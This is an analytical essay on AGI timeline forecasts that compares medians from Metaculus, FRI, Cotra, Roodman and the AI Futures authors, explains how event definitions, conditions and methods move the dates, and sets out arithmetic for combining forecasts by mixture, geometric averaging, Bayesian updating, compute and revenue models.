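Some of the events in the table below have unusual definitions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a company has an "automated coder" when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The event in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

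The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its 2026 panel about AGI. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's definition was AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. FRI's 2022 tournament instead used a checklist, according to Rose Hadshar's write-up of the results. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-style programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

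| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Method | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Roodman | World output becomes infinite | Growth trend since 10,000 BCE | Past pattern continues | 2047 |
| August 2020 | LessWrong thread | AGI, as each person defined it | Judgement, weighted by votes | – | 2047 |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | Computing power needed | – | 2050 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | Revision of the 2020 forecast | – | 2040 |
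| October 2022 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Judgement of a crowd | – | 2028 |
| October 2022 | Metaculus | First general AI system | Judgement of a crowd | – | 2040 |
| October 2022 | FRI experts | One system passes the checklist | Judgement | – | 2046 |
| October 2022 | FRI superforecasters | One system passes the checklist | Judgement | – | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | Judgement | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
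| 2023 | AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers | Full automation of labour | Judgement | – | 2116 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | List of gaps | – | December 2028 |
| April–May 2026 | FRI experts | AGI | Judgement | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | FRI superforecasters | AGI | Judgement | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Judgement of a crowd | – | August 2028 |
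| July 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | Judgement of a crowd | – | October 2032 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Several AI trends | Progress as fast as technically feasible | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | Several AI trends | Progress as fast as technically feasible | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Several AI trends | Progress as fast as technically feasible | January 2030 |
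| November 2026 | AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Trends in the speed of AI progress | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

### Different events

The Metaculus rows show how much the median depends on the event being forecast, even when the forecasters are the same. In July 2026 the site's users had a median of 2028 for weakly general AI and 2032 for the first general AI system, which also needs robotics skills. The median for weakly general AI was also 2028 in October 2022, but the median for the harder event has moved about eight years earlier since then.

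FRI's tournament is a more extreme case. The superforecasters' median for the checklist was 2060, but in a survey soon afterwards, Hadshar reports, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply. They gave a 3.8% chance that by then world output would have risen at least 15% above its previous peak within one year. The two groups weren't identical, since about twice as many people answered the survey as the checklist question, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

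Wording affects forecasts even when the event stays the same. The survey called growth of 15% in a year "transformative AI" and asked for its chance by 2070. It also asked, without that label, for the chance of such growth by 2100. The experts' median answers were 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100, which are inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were inconsistent in the same way, at 3.8% and 3%.

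AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, found the largest gap of this kind. Its respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task 69 years before the full automation of labour. Much of this gap probably comes from how people react to the two phrases, because a machine that is better at every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues also report that framing alone can move a median by 10 to 15 years within a single definition.

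Some forecasts don't define the event they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report grades its past predictions every year, and it marked two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee objects that nobody will be able to grade "AGI 2027", because it is the only prediction that depends on an undefined term.

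### Different conditions

FRI's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. This implies only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) that AGI arrives by 2050, so the panel's median without the assumption is some way beyond that year.

The AI Futures forecasts have a different condition, which is that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose someone gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 on that condition, but also sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. This correction matters in late 2026 because several AI companies have paused parts of their work and their leaders have called for slower progress.

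Both conditions make the published dates earlier, because each leaves out some of the futures in which AGI comes late or never.

### Different methods

A forecaster who lists missing capabilities estimates how long they will take to develop at the recent pace of AI research. In April 2025, Lifland estimated that closing seven such gaps would take about three and a half years at the 2024 rate of progress. Roodman's model uses 36 economic figures covering 12,000 years and no data about AI, so no new AI system can change its forecast. It also predicts the date of explosive economic growth, which may come decades after the AI that causes it.

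People who use no formal model also disagree about whether to rely on recent or long-run evidence. On one team in FRI's tournament, a few members expected AGI within a decade, while others expected it much later. According to the team's summary, the main difference was that the first group projected from the last few years, while the second remembered about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to allow for difficulties.

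Projecting from recent evidence can itself give a range of dates. Lifland and his colleagues no longer rely on a list of gaps. One of the methods in their August 2026 update uses "coding uplift", the number of times faster that engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 when AI becomes an automated coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes

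log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

That gives May 2028. But an experiment by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the uplift starts at 1.2, the gain must grow 95-fold, and the date moves to about May 2029. The forecast therefore shifts by a year because of a disagreement about how useful AI is now, which researchers could in principle settle by experiment.

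It can't shift the forecast by twenty years unless the trend itself fails.

### Unknown obstacles

Lifland and Kokotajlo work together and use the same model, but have very different views about whether something might stop the trend. The table shows the dates by which, as of August 2026, each gave an automated coder a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
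| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for automated coding differ by only about two years, which hides most of their disagreement. Their earliest plausible dates are five months apart, but their latest are forty years apart. Lifland gives a one-in-ten chance that automating coding will take more than four decades, which would require an obstacle that nobody has identified or that has been badly underestimated.

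A list of missing capabilities necessarily leaves out such obstacles. The *AI 2027* group found one missing from its own first model. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) explains that the group had overlooked how much harder further improvements become as AI advances, and that including this made its forecast dates one to two years later.

A trend fitted to a long historical record, by contrast, allows for wars, failed projects and dead ends without anyone having to name them, because the record already includes the delays they caused. But Roodman's record covers delays to economic growth, so it doesn't show how often a promising approach to machine intelligence stops producing progress.

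In a later review of the evidence, Wiblin lists four open questions that separate people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it 15 to 25 years from now. He says nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, whether current training can supply the missing abilities, how far training on coding carries over to messier work, or how much a chip shortage would hold back a company whose researchers were all AI systems. The last three are possible obstacles, and he knows of no published evidence that settles any of them.

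### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023

In November 2023 Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, compared their timelines in a written dialogue on LessWrong. They first agreed on the event to forecast, which was AI becoming able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do entirely remotely in 2023.

| Forecaster | Median wait | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
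| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

The definition can't explain a 36-year spread here, and all three had studied much the same evidence for years.

Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from the computing power that transformative AI might need. Cotra had noticed that turning impressive models into useful products took longer than she expected, and thought similar delays would slow the use of AI in AI research. Kokotajlo replied that much of the delay came from making products suitable for the public, which a company using its own systems could skip. They also disagreed about chips. AI companies could still scale up quickly by buying more of the existing chips, but within a few years further growth would depend on expanding chip production. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably come before that point, while Cotra thought it would probably come after.

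Erdil thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for things to go wrong. He cited Hofstadter's law that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the law applies to plans, not trends. Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, already reflects the delays in past projects, so nobody halves its slope to allow for them.

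Kokotajlo was right about the trend in computing power. But his forecast also needed a step from computing power to AI that can do nearly every remote job, and there was no long trend to base that step on. Erdil's allowance for delay in that step seems reasonable, although the argument doesn't support choosing 40 years over 15.

Cotra and Erdil agreed more about one missing capability, since neither expected AI to get much better within a few years at applying what it learned in one area to another. This was a main reason Erdil expected slow progress, and it added decades to his forecast. It added much less to Cotra's, because she thought companies could get around it by training AI directly on AI research. She thought such a system could speed up the field even if it transferred its skills less well than a person.

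Three years later, AI still can't do 99% of those jobs, and Kokotajlo's median has a year left to run.

### Kokotajlo and Patel in 2025

When Patel published his essay on continual learning in June 2025, Kokotajlo replied that their timelines weren't very different. Patel gave AI a 50% chance of doing a small firm's taxes from start to finish by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thought this roughly matched his own milestone of a superhuman coder, which he expected in early 2028. Continual learning was their "only serious disagreement". Patel's median for AI that learns on the job like a person was 2032, and Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028.

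Both men listed the same missing capability and thought it important. Kokotajlo's date was earlier because he expected superhuman coders to speed up research so much that ideas that seemed likely to come in 2032 would come in 2028.

If the work would take about four years from early 2028 at the normal pace, his argument requires research to go at least four times as fast on average to finish by the end of that year. With research twice as fast, the work would finish in about 2030. His argument also holds only if more research of the present kind eventually produces continual learning.

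Cotra and Erdil disagreed about nearly the same thing in 2023. Among forecasters who are predicting the same event, the spread in medians seems to depend more on whether they think AI can help find the missing capabilities while it still lacks them than on which capabilities they think are missing.

### How medians moved in 2025 and 2026

Medians fell in early 2025, rose later that year and have fallen since, very sharply in November 2026.

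The first fall followed OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. At the start of 2025, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in July 2031, but a year later they expected it in November 2033. Among the reasons Wiblin gives for the delay is that the models' gains in mathematics and coding hadn't carried over to tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event. Another is that more than two thirds of the gain from reasoning seemed to come from running the models for longer on each problem, and there weren't enough chips to multiply that time again. Kokotajlo's median had moved too, from 2027 to 2028, mostly because his group changed its model, though he also thought AI agents were slightly worse than he had expected.

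Programmers' success with Claude Opus 4.5 helped reverse the mood in December 2025. The worry about thinking time also weakened. By July, Wiblin had seen an analysis by the research group Redwood Research that found AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of a person's, even as the tasks got longer. He estimated that the events of 2026 had shortened his own AGI timeline by about a year. Metaculus users had moved their forecast about thirteen months earlier, to October 2032.

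Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this partly to new results from METR, which led him to cut his estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also revised his opinion of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this second change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

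In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70–90%. Until then, AI had progressed roughly as a forecaster somewhat less bullish than the scenario would have predicted.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed these forecasts more than anything else had that year. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model had put the chance of such a large effect by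 November below 4%. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027. The November update reports that all its contributors now think one will probably arrive in 2027.

They reached 2027 by several routes.

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
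| How much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The methods all rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The earliest date is weaker still because it comes from the small fraction of simulated futures to which the model had assigned very low probability, and a model whose predictions have just been badly wrong isn't an obvious guide to what happens next.

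METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is limited by its reliance on well-specified tests and by Anthropic's redactions. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look too large. But METR also thought it might underestimate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

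Some readers thought the forecasters had simply been slow. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published its estimate, a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, six weeks earlier. He changed his own view only slightly. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

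Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November. Inc. Russia connects this with a series of scientific results produced with AI, including the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and adds that many of these results have not yet been independently checked. Naam drew the opposite conclusion from the same month's evidence. He found that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success had grown far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied.

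The large surveys do not yet reflect any of this. FRI questioned its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and AI Impacts' figures date from 2023. AI Impacts' median for machines that outperform people at every task had fallen by 13 years in the year before that. In 2022, FRI's superforecasters gave 2060 for the checklist. In 2026, they gave 2047 for what looks like a much harder event, although the 2047 figure assumes AGI arrives this century. The surveys therefore differ from the newest forecasts partly because they are older, but nobody can tell how much of the gap this explains until the same people answer again.

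## How can the two kinds of forecast be combined into one?

In August 2020, the forecaster datscilly combined the age of AI research with a guess about how far existing methods could go. The age-based part was the rule of thumb that gave a median of 2084, because AI research had lasted 64 years and was as likely as not to need another 64. The full rule puts the chance of AGI within t years at

t / (64 + t)

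This gives a 25% chance of AGI within about 21 years, a 75% chance within 192, and an 11% chance that it takes more than 500. The rule treats 2020 as a random moment in the search for AGI, as likely to be near the start as near the end. It uses no information about what AI systems can do.

The other part was closer to an inside view. datscilly thought that if the machine learning methods of 2020 could scale up to AGI, there was a 50% chance it would arrive between 2028 and 2045. This range still relied partly on the age of the deep learning boom, which datscilly dated to 2012 or 2013.

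If the other 50% splits evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance of AGI by 2045 is 75% on the inside view and 28% on the age rule. Weighting the two equally gives about 52%, which puts the combined median just before 2045, roughly 40 years earlier than the age rule's median. But the inside view applies only if existing methods scale to AGI, so its weight should be the chance that they do. If that chance is one quarter, as Ethan Perez estimates, the chance of AGI by 2045 drops to about 40%.

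### The choice of rule

Datscilly used a mixture, but other ways of combining two forecasts can give very different dates. Suppose that in 2026 a fast forecast, perhaps from a list of missing capabilities, gives a median wait of 6 years for AGI, while a slow forecast, perhaps from economic history, gives a median wait of 50. If both waits are exponentially distributed, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived after t years is 2^(−t/6) on the fast forecast and 2^(−t/50) on the slow one.

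The simplest method is to average the medians:

(6 + 50) / 2 = 28 years, or 2054

An equal mixture averages the probabilities instead. Its median is the time at which the average chance of still waiting falls to one half:

½ × 2^(−t/6) + ½ × 2^(−t/50) = ½, so t ≈ 14.7 years, or about 2041

With 80% of the weight on the slow forecast, the equation becomes

0.2 × 2^(−t/6) + 0.8 × 2^(−t/50) = ½, so t ≈ 34.5 years, or about 2060

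A geometric average works with the two probability densities, which show how thickly each forecast spreads its probability around each date. The forecaster multiplies the densities at every date, takes the square root, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. Here the result is another exponential wait, with a median of

2 / (1/6 + 1/50) ≈ 10.7 years, or about 2037

Leaving out the square root gives plain multiplication, which halves the wait to 5.4 years.

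| Rule | Median | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the densities | 2031 | Both forecasts give separate evidence about the same date |
| Equal geometric average | 2037 | Both give evidence about the same date, and each deserves half its usual force |
| Equal mixture | 2041 | One forecast is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one |
| Average the medians | 2054 | The truth lies midway between the forecasts |
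| Mixture, 80% on the slow forecast | 2060 | One forecast is right, and the slow one is four times as likely to be |

Averaging the medians understates the chance that AGI arrives soon. The fast forecast gives a 29% chance of AGI within three years and the slow one gives 4%. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should mix them equally, which gives 17%. The average of the medians is 28 years, and an exponential wait with that median gives only 7%.

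The geometric average has the opposite fault, since it gives late dates too little probability. An equal mixture gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2076, but the geometric average gives about 4%, because the fast forecast assigns almost no probability to those dates. If either forecast gives a date zero probability, so does the geometric average.

Simply multiplying the two probability densities gives a median earlier than that of either forecast, which looks absurd. This happens because an exponential density is always highest at the start. Multiplying counts the two early peaks as separate pieces of evidence for an early date, when they may only reflect a convenient choice of curve.

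A mixture seems the safest of these rules when the forecasts come from rival theories, but the result then depends heavily on the weights. Raising the weight on the slow forecast from 50% to 80% delays the median by about 20 years.

### The same event and separate evidence

These rules only make sense if both forecasts are about the same event. A forecast from missing capabilities estimates when a capable system will arrive, while a growth model estimates when world output will change, which may be decades later. Suppose the slow forecast's median of 50 years is the wait for explosive growth, and the forecaster expects AI 20 years before that. The median wait for AI is then 30 years. This correction matters more when the slow forecast has more weight. If the new wait is also exponential, the median of the equal mixture moves only from 2041 to 2038, but the median of the mixture with 80% on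 the slow forecast moves from 2060 to 2048.

The two forecasts must also assume the same conditions. If one assumes no deliberate slowdown and the other does not, the first needs to account for a possible slowdown before the two can be combined.

The combination must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 25% chance of AGI by 2035, or odds of 1 to 3, and each finds evidence that triples the odds. Each now gives a 50% chance. If they found separate evidence, someone combining their forecasts should triple the original odds twice, reaching 3 to 1, or 75%. If both had read the same METR report, the combined forecast should still be 50%.

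For example, SDM's list-based forecast from 2020 already drew some support for its peak around 2050 from Roodman's growth model, so averaging it with Roodman's own date of 2047 would count the growth record twice.

### Starting from the long record

Another approach uses the long record only as a starting point, called a prior, and then updates it on evidence about AI systems. The update follows Bayes' rule:

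new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI is near / chance of the evidence if it is not)

In 2026 AI research is 70 years old, so datscilly's rule gives a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance of AGI by 2036, which is odds of 1 to 7. If recent progress was five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise to 5 to 7, or about 42%. If it was twenty times as likely, the chance rises to 74%.

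Nobody can measure that ratio, but thinking about it helps to separate strong evidence from weak evidence. Progress in mathematics might have been almost as likely even if lasting memory were to remain unsolved for fifty years, so it should change the odds only a little. A system that kept learning on the job for six months would be much stronger evidence. Forecasters can therefore use a list of missing capabilities to identify in advance which kinds of progress would be most informative, as well as to add up how long the capabilities might take.

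The passing of time is evidence too. In the equal mixture above, suppose AGI has not arrived by 2032. The fast forecast gave that a 50% chance and the slow one about 92%, so the weight on the fast forecast should fall from 50% to

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.92) ≈ 35%

A forecaster can use the same method with a prior based on economic growth, but that prior gives the chance of explosive growth. The forecaster still has to convert this into a chance of AI arriving, because the two are different events.

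### Roodman's objection to mixing

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), often called the biological anchors report, forecasts transformative AI by combining several estimates of how much computation developers would need for training. Each estimate, or anchor, is based on a comparison with biology. Some anchors are for training a neural network comparable to the human brain. They differ in whether the network can learn from short tasks or needs long ones, which require much more computation. Another anchor is the computation that evolution used to produce human intelligence, which Cotra treated as a soft upper limit. She gave each anchor a probability and averaged the resulting distributions.

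Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected that these frameworks contradict one another. In principle they all measure the same thing and so ought to agree, and he thought that averaging them threw this information away. He wrote that in pure Bayesian reasoning, the probability distributions from several uncertain measurements of one quantity should be multiplied together and rescaled.

Mixing and multiplying differ most when the forecasts are far apart. Suppose one forecast is a bell curve centred on 2035 and another is a bell curve centred on 2075, each with a standard deviation of five years. A mixture has two separate humps with almost nothing between them. Multiplication gives a single narrow hump centred on 2055, with a 95% range of 2048 to 2062. Yet 2055 is four standard deviations from both centres, so the first forecast gives only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of a date of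 2055 or later, and the second gives the same chance of 2055 or earlier.

Roodman recognised that a combined forecast could fall in this gap between the two frameworks. He advised looking for the least implausible way to reconcile them instead of applying the formula mechanically. Doing so might lead to a single, better framework.

His own proposal had two levels of training. At the lower level, a developer trains one neural network, much as an animal learns while growing up. At the upper level, researchers try different designs, much as evolution selected among different brains, and each trial requires a full lower-level training run. One calculation then includes both the compute for learning and the compute for finding a good design, instead of treating them as competing anchors.

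A reader defended Cotra by arguing that her anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative AI will look like. That system can't both learn from short tasks and need long ones. Nobody knows which hypothesis is right, so the natural approach is to give each a probability. Multiplying the anchors together would make sense only if they were different sources of information about one requirement.

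This defence seems right about most of the anchors. But Roodman's advice is still useful when two forecasts disagree by decades, because people can often trace the disagreement to a particular assumption. If the forecaster with the later date thinks AI can't speed up research without lasting memory, a modeller can add that assumption and see how much the date changes.

Another reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines* objected to averaging Cotra's date with one from the growth trend. The reviewer compared her framework to a climate model, and trend extrapolation to extending a graph of past temperatures. The reviewer thought everyone should start with her framework and adjust its inputs, adding anything it leaves out. That goes too far if every version of the framework shares the same mistake. Giving some weight to a different kind of forecast helps protect against such mistakes.

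### Computing power needed and affordable

Cotra's framework links capability and economics by comparing how much computing power AI needs with how much developers can afford. The amount they can afford in a given year depends on three things:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the chance that it requires no more effective compute than is available by then. The wider economy limits spending, because even a huge project can use only a limited share of national output.

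The original report had a median of 2050, according to the AI Futures Project. Earlier forecasts used simpler comparisons with the brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record. That is a fair description of Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions so far, but Moravec's two dates are 30 years apart.

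People who accept the framework can still get very different dates from it. Hadshar describes an experiment that replaced some of the inputs to Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The model is similar to Cotra's but estimates the requirement from how AI performance improves with computing power.

| Source of inputs | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly gain in algorithms (powers of ten) | Median for transformative AI |
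|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 34–91% | 0.21–0.65 | 2036 |
| Tournament experts | 6–20% | 0.15–0.23 | 2052 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 6–11% | 0.09–0.20 | 2065 |

Growth in spending made the largest difference, followed closely by progress in algorithms. Together they raise effective compute by roughly 0.63 powers of ten a year at the middle of Epoch's ranges, compared with about 0.18 at the middle of the superforecasters' ranges. If AI required 100,000 times more effective compute, the wait would be about 8 years with Epoch's inputs and 28 with the superforecasters', before allowing for cheaper chips.

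Some forecasters in the tournament thought the era of easy money was ending, or that companies would soon buy less computing power. In this framework, these economic judgments matter as much as judgments about which capabilities AI lacks.

The model's results were also far from the forecasters' own overall estimates. With the superforecasters' inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median estimate was under 4%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the forecasters were asked about 15% growth in world output within a year. But they may also have doubted that enough computing power would produce transformative AI, and the model can't represent that doubt just through slower growth in spending.

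### Automation that speeds up research

Unlike Cotra's original model, Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch's GATE represent in detail how AI could speed up its own development. Both start with an estimate of the computing power needed for AGI, then divide AI research into many tasks and let AI systems automate more of them as effective compute grows.

The extra research improves algorithms, which raises effective compute again. This loop slows because each improvement in algorithms is harder to make than the last, and a shortage of computing power for experiments can also limit the gain from automation. GATE also includes the wider economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips.

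The gap in effective compute between automating 20% of research tasks and automating all of them is an important input to both models. Suppose the gap is a factor of 1,000, or three tenfold steps, each of which would take a year at the normal pace. If progress runs 1.25 times as fast during the first step, twice as fast during the second and five times as fast during the last, the steps take 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 years, so the gap closes in 18 months instead of three years.

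This structure avoids the circular argument in using Roodman's growth curve to date AI. The feedback starts weak and strengthens only as AI takes over more work, so the model does not assume that the loop is already at full strength. But someone still has to estimate the gap, and there is no example of full automation to measure it from.

Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI with his original inputs. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updated inputs give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median inputs give 2034. A forecaster who averaged the old dates would have missed the shift to earlier ones, but a forecaster using the models can trace it to faster growth in their inputs.

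Cotra's view has moved well beyond the original report. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted her as saying that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

### The update of August 2026

The AI Futures model has a similar feedback loop but no longer uses the brain to estimate how much effective compute is needed. The August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues estimates the requirement for an automated coder in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. Each estimate goes into the same model of AI progress, and each forecaster combines the three resulting distributions using their own weights.

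Coding uplift gets the most weight, partly because the forecasters find it clearer what uplift would correspond to an automated coder than what time horizon or revenue would. The remaining uncertainty about the threshold also has little effect on the date. Kokotajlo's simple version puts an automated coder at an uplift of 20, while the full model's median is 32. At his five-month doubling time, the higher figure delays the date by only

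log₂(31/19) × 5 ≈ 3.5 months

The weakness is that today's uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic staff reported a median uplift of 1.25 in September 2025, in a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and a geometric average of 4 in April 2026. The two figures may not be comparable, but taken literally they imply that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

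Another clue comes from OpenAI, which asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If that was the most they would give up, six people with agents are worth about ten without them, an uplift of roughly 1.7. This matches Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour as a whole, an estimate Kokotajlo had used in the August forecast. The survey is still weak evidence, because it asked about a trade nobody will make.

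Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods independently gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than independent results would, because all three methods use the same model of how effective compute grows and the same person chose the uncertain inputs. Lifland and his colleagues acknowledge that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift figures.

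After mixing the methods, each forecaster adjusted the result by judgment. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because AI progress had been running at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if that pace continued, or in early 2028 if progress ran at 60% of the scenario's speed.

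### From revenue to a date

Revenue is an economic measurement, but unlike world output it responds directly to what AI systems can do. The simplest method extends AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put frontier AI revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion requires a 5,000-fold increase:

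ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 ≈ 6 years, or the end of 2031

If revenue only doubled each year, it would take about 12 years, until early 2038. Even that growth would be extraordinary. You and Bye (2026) write in *An update on AI's most important number* that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been exceptions. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026.

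The August update uses revenue more carefully. It relates the leading AI developer's revenue to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue the leading developer would have when it first built an automated coder, then use this relationship to convert the guess into a capability score. The model estimates when AI will reach that score, with a later date if data centre construction slows and an earlier one if AI speeds up research.

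The guessed threshold matters much more here than for coding uplift. Suppose the leading company earns $50 billion a year in August 2026. The table shows when it would reach two possible thresholds if revenue kept growing at a constant rate.

| Yearly growth | $500 billion | $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2027 | 2029 |
| Threefold | 2028 | 2030 |
| Twofold | 2029 | 2033 |

Sixfold growth is in the middle of the forecasters' range of five- to sevenfold. They chose that range based on their judgment that Anthropic's tenfold growth will slow soon.

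A comment under the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues suggests a less arbitrary threshold: the point when AI coding revenue is about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. This threshold is more clearly connected to the event, but revenue can still be a poor measure of capability. Competition might make automated coding so cheap that AI companies earn far less from it than engineers used to earn. Or revenue might pass the threshold because people use much more software, even though employers still need engineers for the hardest work.

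Revenue also depends on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margins. It doesn't directly count internal use, so an AI developer that kept its best system for its own research would earn nothing directly from it. This omission could matter, because OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month.

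Revenue still has an advantage over benchmarks. Naam argues that time horizons overstate what AI can do at work because they measure tidy tasks. Customers also pay for help with untidy tasks, so revenue partly avoids this problem. But while revenue shows that customers find AI useful, it doesn't show how close AI is to working without them.
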